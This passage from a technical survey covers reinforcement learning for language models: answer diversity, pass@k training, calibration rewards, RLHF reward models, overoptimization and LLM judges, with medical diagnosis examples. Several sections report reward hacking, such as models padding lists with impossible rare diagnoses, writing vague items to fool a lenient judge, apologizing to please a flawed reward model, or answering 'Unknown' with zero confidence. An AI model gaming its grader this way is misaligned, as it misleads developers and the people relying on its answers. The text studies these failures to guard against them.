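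Large commercial models also repeat themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 128 graph problems in all eight attempts at each, but 95% of the pairs of correct answers to the same problem were identical. Even 512 attempts missed most of the known solutions. These models' training is not public, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition. Different models tend to give different solutions, and d'Aliberti and colleagues found that mixing responses from two models covered more of them.

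In these tasks, every valid solution earns the full reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) explain in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* why one solution still displaces the others. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. In a group of 16 samples, the first appears 4.8 times on average and the second 1.6 times. Training reinforces each appearance equally, so the first answer gains three times as much and will appear even more often in the next group. An answer whose probability has fallen to 0.01 appears in only 15% of groups, so it has little chance to recover. In a small artificial model, Lochab and colleagues saw one answer, determined by chance, take over even when all the correct answers started out equally likely.

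Dang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with a small enough step size, that REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty always end with a single answer. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a KL penalty preserves some of the original model's diversity but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

### Rewarding a group of samples for its best member

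One remedy is to train on pass@k, so that a group of k samples earns the reward if at least one of them is correct. This requires an estimate of pass@k from a limited number of samples. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model writes eight responses and two are correct. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only wrong responses. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. One could also put the observed success rate of 25% into the formula 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ, which gives 0.68, but that method gives too low a figure on average. The counting method is correct on average.

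*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) uses the same counting to weight each response in training. In the basic version, every response in a successful group gets credit. In the example, each correct response gets a weight of 0.50 and each wrong one 0.36, because wrong responses are often in groups that succeed. The experiments use a stricter version, in which a response gets credit only for groups that would have failed without it. Wrong responses then get a weight of 0. Each correct response is the only correct one in 20 of the 70 groups, so its weight is 0.29.

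| Correct responses out of 8 | Weight of each when k = 1 | Weight of each when k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0 |

With six correct responses, every group of four succeeds with or without any given member, so there is nothing left to gain. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that, in general, the gradient of pass@k for a prompt is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − ρ)ᵏ⁻¹, where ρ is the model's success rate on that prompt. This factor is k times the chance that the other k − 1 samples all fail. For k = 4, it is 2.9 when the model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.5 when it succeeds half the time. Training on pass@k therefore shifts weight from easy prompts to hard ones.

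Walder and Karkhanis trained Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters for different values of k and tested it on new problems.

| Trained for | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@16 | Coding, pass@1 | Coding, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2% | 42.6% | 37.7% | 61.0% |
| k = 4 | 21.3% | 47.1% | 36.5% | 69.5% |
| k = 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% | 35.8% | 71.9% |

Training for k = 8 raised pass@16 by 6 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by less than two points. Like the fall in coverage under SFT, the conflict between pass@k and pass@1 arises between prompts, not within a single one. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that a training step that improves pass@k can lower pass@1 when the hard prompts, which pass@k training weights more heavily, push the model in a different direction from the easy ones.

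Developers can largely avoid the drop in pass@1 by changing k during training. When Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1, pass@k improved for every k above 1 and pass@1 was no worse. On a set of visual puzzles that the models could rarely solve, a higher k improved pass@1 too. Training with k = 8 reached 27%, while ordinary training stalled at 2%.

The weights in the table of correct responses are never negative, which makes the gradient noisy, as in REINFORCE without a baseline. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a baseline that makes the weights in each group add up to zero. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the gradient's variance by 77% and improved pass@256 by 2.4%.

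### When pass@k preserves alternatives

Training on pass@k can preserve alternative answers when the label is uncertain, even though the reward for each patient still comes from a single label. Of the hundred near-identical patients, 40 are labelled pneumonia, 35 heart failure, 15 a COPD flare-up and 10 something else. A model that always answers "pneumonia" has an expected pass@3 of 0.40. The best policy for three independent samples gives pneumonia a probability of 46%, heart failure 42% and COPD 12%, which raises the expected pass@3 to 0.67.

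When several answers to a question are correct, pass@k with a right-or-wrong reward does not favor a model that gives more of them, because the score depends only on the total probability of a correct response. If heart failure and pneumonia both count as correct for a patient, a model that always says "pneumonia" gets the same perfect score as one that alternates between them.

Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* that no objective of this kind can be relied on to recover every separate explanation of an outcome. In one of their examples, a server goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. A model that always names the power supply as the cause has a perfect pass@k, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next outage needs to know the other causes too. Their method compares the proposals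 in a group, credits each one for the part of the answer that the group would lose without it, and gives no credit for repeated or needlessly long explanations.

Other methods also reward variety among correct answers. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty to GRPO that shifts probability towards underrepresented correct responses. This raised pass@64 on one mathematics competition by up to 10 points. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model has found and regularly train the model on all of them equally. This extra step is a form of SFT on the model's own verified answers, and it improved accuracy and diversity at three model sizes.

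These methods need a checker that accepts more than one answer. If the only accepted answer for a patient is pneumonia, heart failure is never added to the store of correct solutions. Training on pass@k works with only one accepted answer per patient, but it draws samples independently, so some attempts are wasted on repeated answers. In the hundred-patient example, three samples from the best policy include the label 67% of the time, while one response that names pneumonia, heart failure and COPD includes it 90% of the time.

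### Several answers in one response

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write such responses. The prompt asks for exactly K different answers after one passage of reasoning, and the reward is the number of them that are correct:

R = Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*]

Here aᵢ is the i-th answer and Y* is the set of accepted answers. A response that repeats an answer gets no reward. The method is called Multi-Answer RL.

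The reward encourages different behavior depending on K and the number of accepted answers, N. With one accepted answer and K = 1, it is the usual right-or-wrong reward. With one accepted answer and a larger K, it rewards having the label anywhere in the list. Puri and colleagues call this a pass@K objective, though the model writes the K answers together and can avoid repeats. With several accepted answers, the reward increases as the list includes more of them. In every case, the expected reward is the sum of the answers' probabilities of being correct, so the best response lists the K answers most likely to be correct. The fixed length prevents the endless lists that such rewards can otherwise produce.

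The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three datasets. One of them, DDXPlus, contains descriptions of patients' symptoms and medical history, each with a set of plausible diagnoses. The table compares ways of getting three answers from the model on this dataset. For the model sampled three times, top-1 accuracy is the accuracy of one randomly chosen sample.

| Training | How the model gives three answers | Coverage | Top-1 accuracy | Share of answers that differ | Tokens |
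|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One list | 0.31 | 0.24 | 93% | 1,131 |
| One answer | Three samples | 0.62 | 0.50 | 62% | 1,191 |
| One answer | One list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 99% | 695 |
| Three answers | One list | 0.79 | 0.42 | 100% | 677 |

Compared with sampling the single-answer model three times, Multi-Answer RL raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79 and used little more than half the tokens, but top-1 accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The training itself probably did not cause this fall, because asking the single-answer model for a list had already lowered its top-1 accuracy to 0.42 (third row). Training on lists then raised coverage without changing top-1 accuracy. The reward did little to encourage a better first answer, because it does not depend on the order of the list. A reward that is higher when the correct answer appears earlier, such as reciprocal rank, would encourage the model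 to improve its first answer.

The coverage figures are more reliable for comparing methods than as absolute scores, because Puri and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of the answers that are correct but label the results as the average number correct per set. They also report that lists contained more correct diagnoses as K rose from 2 to 5, while an appendix shows coverage falling from 0.78 to 0.62. Both can be true if the appendix reports fractions, since each additional diagnosis is less likely to be correct than the ones before it.

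The second dataset, HotPotQA-Modified, has questions that require facts from two paragraphs, one or both of which the researchers removed. Each question has one accepted answer, which the model often has to guess. The third, MBPP, consists of short programming tasks that a model can solve in several ways.

| Dataset | Measure | One-answer training, three samples | One-answer training, one list | Three-answer training, one list |
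|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA-Modified | Coverage | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | Top-1 accuracy | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| MBPP | Coverage | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| MBPP | Top-1 accuracy | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

On HotPotQA-Modified, more than half of the gain in coverage came from asking for a list of answers, and top-1 accuracy did not fall. On MBPP, Multi-Answer RL greatly improved both coverage and top-1 accuracy, but the single-answer model was a weak baseline. Its top-1 accuracy was 0.29, while the untrained model reached 0.34 when asked for three programs.

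MBPP also shows how a test for different answers can be too lenient. Two programs count as different if their syntax trees differ, so a trivial rewrite counts as a new answer. In one published example, the model had to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Its first and third programs both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, but the third stores the text in variables first. A similarly lenient test could count "pneumonia" and "lung infection" as two answers in a medical list.

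### Why honest confidence earns the most

Puri and colleagues also trained models to write a confidence between 0 and 1 next to each answer, since a plain ranked list doesn't include probabilities. They built on an earlier method for single answers, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the *Brier score* from the usual reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

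Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it is correct and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first term is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. For example, if heart failure has a 50% chance of being the label, an output of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.25, and an output of 0.9 gives 0.41.

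Some plausible penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the confidence q and the outcome, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p). This is lowest at q = 1 when p is above one half and at q = 0 when p is below one half, so a model would learn to exaggerate.

The reward must also favor correct answers. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, the single-answer reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model should still choose the most likely answer. With the Brier penalty alone, the average is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0 when p is 0 or 1. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

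Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Brier penalty alone had an accuracy close to zero on all four datasets. They also tried a correctness reward with twice the usual penalty. The expected reward is then 2p² − p, which is negative for any p below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a higher reward on hard questions. On their version of HotPotQA-Modified, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, down from 63% and 21% with a reward for correctness alone. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the usual penalty, accuracy stayed at 63% and 20%.

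For a list, Puri and colleagues subtract the average Brier score of the K answers from the number of correct ones. An answer with probability p of being correct, and p as its stated confidence, then contributes p − p(1 − p)/K on average, which also grows with p. The best response therefore still names the K most likely answers, and now gives their true probabilities. The reward ignores the order in which the model writes the answers, but a program can sort them by confidence. For a dataset with one label per patient, the "true probability" is the chance that a diagnosis matches the label.

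Developers can also choose whether they would rather have a model err toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed proper rewards that penalize one more than the other, and the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfident models.

### How well the stated confidences match reality

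Researchers often measure honesty with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An ECE of 0 is perfect. The table shows the ECE for the first answer.

| Training | DDXPlus | HotPotQA-Modified | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
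| One answer, with Brier penalty | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with Brier penalty | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The penalty almost eliminated the error on DDXPlus. It also reduced the error in the model's implied chance that at least one of its three answers was correct, from 0.13 to 0.02. With the penalty, training on three answers instead of one again raised coverage, from 0.65 to 0.77, but lowered top-1 accuracy, from 0.55 to 0.43.

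On MBPP the penalty reduced the error, but the remaining average gap of 0.37 is too large for the confidences to be useful. On HotPotQA-Modified, the three-answer model was much worse calibrated than the single-answer model with the same kind of penalty. Puri and colleagues found that it strongly tended to give three confidences that added up to 1. Its lists contained the right answer less than 30% of the time, so well-calibrated confidences would usually have added up to far less.

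The reward favors lower confidences in such cases, but the model apparently produced too few responses with a low total confidence for training to reinforce. A published DDXPlus example shows the same pattern. For a man coughing up blood, the model gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. These add up to 1, although they did not have to, since several diagnoses could be correct at once. Pneumonia and tuberculosis were among the nine accepted diagnoses, but pulmonary embolism was not.

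Confidences that add up to 100% imply to a doctor that the right diagnosis must be on the list. This could strengthen the illusion of completeness that Spitzer and colleagues suspected in their trial with radiologists. One possible remedy is a final entry for "something else", which would count only towards the Brier penalty and be correct whenever the label is missing from the list. The model's confidences could then keep adding up to 100% without overstating, in a hard case, the chance that the list contains the right diagnosis.

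## Rewards from learned preference models and language-model judges

Nearly every reward described so far compares the model's output with a recorded answer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) needs no such answer. People compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Two doctors who disagree about the breathless patient's diagnosis, for example, may still agree on which of two lists is better, and RLHF can use that comparison.

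### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the scores of two responses into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training minimizes −log P for the choice that the annotator actually made.

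Suppose list A gives the breathless patient heart failure, pneumonia and a COPD flare-up, while list B gives only heart failure. The reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a doctor prefers A is 0.69. If the doctor chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores would raise A's score and lower B's by 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 each, bringing the predicted probability to 0.81. If the doctor chooses B, the loss is 1.17 and the scores move more than twice as far in the opposite direction.

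The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Such shifts do not affect GRPO, because it compares responses to the same prompt with each other.

When annotators rank more than two responses, the Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For responses in the order 1 to n,

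P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ n) = Πᵢ exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(rₙ))

If a third list C scores −0.5, the probability of choosing A first is 0.61 and the probability of then choosing B is 0.71, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.44. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. In RLHF the ranked objects are whole responses, but the formula would work equally well for the diagnoses within one list if a panel of doctors had ranked them.

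### Maximizing the score without straying too far

The policy then maximizes the learned score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into J gives

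J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive. J is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when π equals π*. The earlier formula for single answers is a special case where the probability of matching the label replaces the learned score.

Suppose the reference model writes list A with probability 0.10 and list B with probability 0.30. At β = 0.5, the score difference of 0.8 multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1.6), or about 5, so A becomes 1.7 times as likely as B. At β = 0.1, the factor is almost 3,000, and the policy almost never writes B, even though the reward model predicts that a doctor would choose A over B only 69% of the time.

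### When a higher score means a worse answer

The reward model only approximates people's preferences, and strong optimization shifts probability toward responses that the model scores too highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4. The learned score gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. To work through the example, suppose the rare answer scores 1 on that feature and the other two score 0.

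| KL coefficient β | Share of the rare answer | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The learned score rises all the way down the table, but true quality peaks at β = 0.1 and then falls below its starting level. Researchers call this *over-optimization*. An ordinary test of the reward model would hardly reveal this problem, because the original model seldom produces the overrated answer. Given two different answers sampled from the original model, the reward model ranks them correctly 92% of the time.

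Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

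They optimized in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other, *best-of-n*, leaves the model unchanged, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

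Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, although reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

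Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far past the point where length helps. Random noise in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. If the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed, choosing responses with higher scores still raises true quality, though by less than the score rises. When the noise has half the variance of quality, true quality rises on average by two thirds as much as the score.

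The experiment used a reward model as its gold standard, so it leaves out a second source of error, which is that annotators can choose a response that only looks good. Doctors comparing lists of diagnoses might, for instance, favor a list because it includes a familiar disease or has a confident tone.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

The 2022 study found no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. Leaving aside a factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

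σ √(2 × min(K, log M))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and σ measures how much responses vary in quality. The formula comes from a simple fact about choosing the best of many random draws. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of m draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. The comparisons let a developer choose among a number of responses that grows with M, and the logarithm makes each further improvement more expensive.

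Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise the maximum gain by only 41% and double the divergence worth allowing, K. Setting K lower than this wastes information in the comparisons, and setting it higher risks letting the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. But for the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about equally well. They selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, so the formula still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

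Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods rearrange the equation for π* so that the policy's own probabilities serve as the score, and train on the comparisons with a supervised loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also describes how models trained with these methods improve and then decline. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

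### Recent failures and attempted remedies

True quality can fall without rising first, even as the reward increases. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO on a reward that tracked accuracy poorly. Over the first 45 of 476 steps, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. After training, the model gave wrong answers to 141 of 320 questions that it had previously answered correctly, and it corrected only four of its earlier wrong answers. Its responses had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

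The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, which shows that accuracy can fall sharply even when the logged divergence is small. Training programs often record KL divergence per token, so this value may not be comparable with those in the scaling studies.

Other imperfect rewards do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks responses correctly. Errors matter when they favor particular kinds of response. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologized persistently, and training collapsed.

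That paper's remedy is to keep adapting the reward model during training, with the policy's internal activations as an extra input. The activations differed clearly between eight responses that exploited the reward and eight normal ones. An older remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of this add b d log k to the final gold score if the constants in their formula stay the same from round to round. Four rounds would then add only twice as much as two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimization but that the gains shrink with each round.

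The training objective can also account for uncertainty in the learned scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) seeks a policy that would perform close to the best possible under any set of scores near the learned ones. This reduces the incentive to concentrate on one response with a suspiciously high score, but it also makes the policy more cautious about unusual responses that really are better.

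### Judges rank better than they score

A language-model judge writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. It can use what the model has learned about language and medicine, and developers can change its criteria by editing the prompt. Researchers call a judge trained on human preferences a *generative reward model*.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a generative reward model and an ordinary one from the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same preference data. The generative model was much better at picking the preferred response from a pair, but had little advantage when used as the reward for reinforcement learning. The usual method is to use the probability that the generative model assigns to the verdict "A is better" as A's reward. Once the model has written out its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, whether one response is slightly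 better than the other or far better.

Their alternative uses only the judge's verdicts. The judge compares the sampled responses with each other, and each response earns a point for every comparison it wins. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, the resulting model won 41.3% of comparisons, against 35.8% with the probability-based reward. Comparing every pair among sixteen responses takes 120 verdicts. For larger groups, comparing each response with a few fixed ones takes fewer verdicts. With three fixed responses, a group of sixteen would require 48.

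Counting wins only partly measures how much better one response is than another, although Wang and colleagues argue that it captures this difference. When four responses in a clear order are compared in pairs, they win three, two, one and zero comparisons, whether they are nearly equal or very different in quality. The difference between two responses' win counts reflects the size of the gap in quality only if other responses fall between them.

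A judge's verdicts can also contradict each other. It may prefer list A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. Wang and colleagues ask the judge about each pair several times and take a majority vote. If a cycle remains, they reverse the verdict with the weakest support. For example, if the votes were 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, they would reverse the 3–2 verdict.

Human annotators sometimes agree with a prompted language-model judge rather than with a reward model. *CycleAlign* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ChatGPT's rankings of responses. On prompts that test harmlessness, a reward model scored this model lower than one trained on human preferences with an existing method (71.3 against 73.1). Human annotators, however, preferred the new model's responses in 69% of comparisons and the older method's in 22%. GPT-4, used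 as a judge, gave similar results, at 70% and 29%.

### A judge that compares lists with a label

In medical training, the judge usually has the narrower task of deciding which item on the model's list, if any, matches the label. This solves the problem of synonyms but still requires a label, and a judge that follows its instructions gives no credit for heart failure when the label is pneumonia.

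Taveekitworachai and colleagues repeated their list training with a different judge and with a shorter prompt. They trained all three models in the table only on lists, with the judge-based reciprocal-rank reward. In every test, the judge was GPT-4.1 mini with the full instructions.

| Judge during training | Multiple choice | Short answer | List accuracy | List MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, full instructions | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
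| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full instructions | 33.1% | 43.2% | 59.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, short instructions | 19.0% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 26.2% |

With Gemini as the judge, the model's lists were about as good, but it kept all of its original accuracy on short answers. The researchers do not explain why. The 13-point difference is no larger than that between two apparently identical runs with the text-matching reward, so it may be partly chance.

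The list results in the second row are more informative because the Gemini version, unlike the first model, was trained and tested with different judges. It still reached an MRR of 48.0%, six points above SFT on lists. Most of the benefit of the judge reward therefore does not come from learning the quirks of one judge, although both judges had the same instructions.

The third row gives the results with a shorter version of those instructions. The full version contains fourteen rules, which exclude items that are vague, name several conditions, repeat a word, or hide a list by replacing commas with other symbols. The short version only tells the judge to find the item equivalent to the label, allowing for differences in wording. Under that prompt, the model learned to write vague items or to group several answers in one. Its training rewards were higher than with the full instructions, but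 its test MRR was little more than half as high, a drop of 22 points that far exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

The text-matching reward for short answers had led to the same exploit. A more intelligent grader did not prevent it, because the short prompt included no instruction to reject such answers. Even the long prompt has conflicting rules for near-identical items. Under one rule the judge should accept the first of them, but under another such items are invalid, so the verdict on a list with both "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" depends on which rule the judge applies.

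### Two exploits in pathology

Hua and colleagues met similar problems when they trained their model to diagnose tissue samples. They used a rank-based reward, and a judge model with 32 billion parameters found the label's position in the ranked answers. Models learned to add the same rare diseases to every case because these were occasionally correct. Some were impossible, such as a cancer of an organ that the patient's sex does not have. Models also gave diagnoses broad enough to cover many diseases, and the judge tended to accept them.

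When only one list in a GRPO group contains the label, that list has a large advantage however small its reward. This may be how the model learned the first exploit, even though a correct diagnosis in tenth place receives almost no reward.

The researchers added two checks to the judge's prompt:

- *Conflict detection* looks for diagnoses that clearly contradict the label, such as testicular cancer when the true diagnosis is ovarian cancer, and for diseases that do not exist.
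- *Differential-as-mirror* catches vague answers by comparing each diagnosis with the alternatives that the original case report discussed. These are similar to the true diagnosis but wrong. A precise diagnosis should match at most one or two of them, so one that fits most of them is too broad.

If either check finds a problem, the whole list gets no credit for the diagnosis and a 0.3-point penalty. A ten-item list with the correct diagnosis first would normally earn about 0.7, so a single absurd addition lowers its score by about one point.

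The second check is clever because it uses information that most datasets discard. A case report that explains why a tumor is not a melanoma or a lymphoma provides a ready-made test for vagueness. But only 384 of the 959 training cases included such alternatives. Conflict detection is also limited because the judge is given the label but not the patient's details. If the patient is a man and the label is lung cancer, the judge can't use the patient's sex to rule out ovarian cancer.

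The trained model still gave vague answers. For the patient with Kaposi sarcoma, it listed "metastatic tumor", "metastatic epithelial tumor" and "metastatic mesenchymal tumor", although the prompt had asked for specific diagnoses. Hua and colleagues did not train a version without the two checks, so the checks' effect is unknown. The test judges' instructions included neither check and allowed "a close approximation" of the true diagnosis, so vague answers may also have raised the test scores.

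### Disagreement between judges

Hua and colleagues tested the model with three judges, none of which had scored it in training, though one, DeepSeek-R1, had simulated the laboratory results for the training cases. They also asked a human expert to grade 50 of the cases. Agreement between the expert and the judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.72 on whether a list contained the diagnosis and 0.65 on whether the final diagnosis was correct. The second figure may be lower because that decision often depends on finer distinctions between related diseases.

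Even with this level of agreement, results can differ greatly between judges. The table shows the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis according to each judge, for the same 110 English-language cases. DiagAgent is a diagnostic model from another group.

| Judge | Hua and colleagues' model, 7B parameters | DiagAgent, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 68.8% | 53.6% |
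| GPT-5 | 56.4% | 44.5% |

DiagAgent leads by almost five points when DeepSeek-R1 is the judge, but trails by 12 and 15 points with the other two judges. A study with only one judge could have reported either model as the winner. Averaging over several judges, as Hua and colleagues did, reduces each judge's influence but doesn't remove errors they share. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system against new human judgments and deliberately difficult prompts, however high its reward.

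Judges also increase the computing resources needed for training. Hua and colleagues reserved four of their eight graphics processors for the judge. Training took 40 hours, or about 28 without the second verdict on whether the proposed tests made sense. A judge with 7 billion parameters almost halved the resources needed for judging but made serious mistakes, including miscounting the items on the list. Developers could avoid the miscounting by using the judge only to check whether each item matches and an ordinary program to determine the positions.

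## What a single fixed label leaves out

A judge that compares a list with a label can recognise synonyms, but it cannot check whether the label is the right standard. Under RFT, the model may write any list for the breathless patient, in any wording and after any reasoning, but the score depends only on where pneumonia appears, because that is the diagnosis the hospital recorded. RFT with a label-matching reward therefore uses no more information about the right answer than SFT on the single word "pneumonia".

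### Four ways a label falls short

A sensible diagnosis can fail to match the label for four different reasons. The table applies each of them to the breathless patient.

| Problem | The breathless patient | What the dataset should record |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers are valid | He has both pneumonia and heart failure | Both diagnoses |
| The question lacks information | He has one disease, but the description omits the X-ray that would show which | The probability of each disease, given the description |
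| Experts disagree | Doctors who read the same file reach different conclusions | How many doctors chose each diagnosis |
| The label is wrong | He had heart failure, and someone entered the wrong code | The corrected diagnosis |

Heart failure scores 0 in all four cases, so the scores don't show which problem a question has. Puri and colleagues distinguish two of these problems with the example of a patient who has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The doctor suspects appendicitis or a kidney stone but can't yet tell which, so the question "What is the cause?" has one correct answer that nobody knows. Either a blood count or a urine test would be an appropriate way to find out, so the question "Which test should come next?" has two correct answers.

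### How often exam questions have these problems

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab and colleagues (2024) checked the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, which follow the style of the US medical licensing exam. They recruited 18 primary care physicians and collected at least three opinions on each question. Each physician first chose one or more of the four options and noted whether anything was missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result. The physicians then saw the official answer and could change their choice.

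All three members of a committee flagged 3.8% of the questions as lacking information, 2.9% as probably having a wrong label and 0.7% as having more than one correct option. When a majority vote was enough, the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

Even the unanimous figures are less strict than they seem. The researchers formed each committee by drawing three ratings at random and could draw the same physician's rating more than once. These repeats make unanimity easier to reach, and for a question with only three ratings, 78% of committees contain one.

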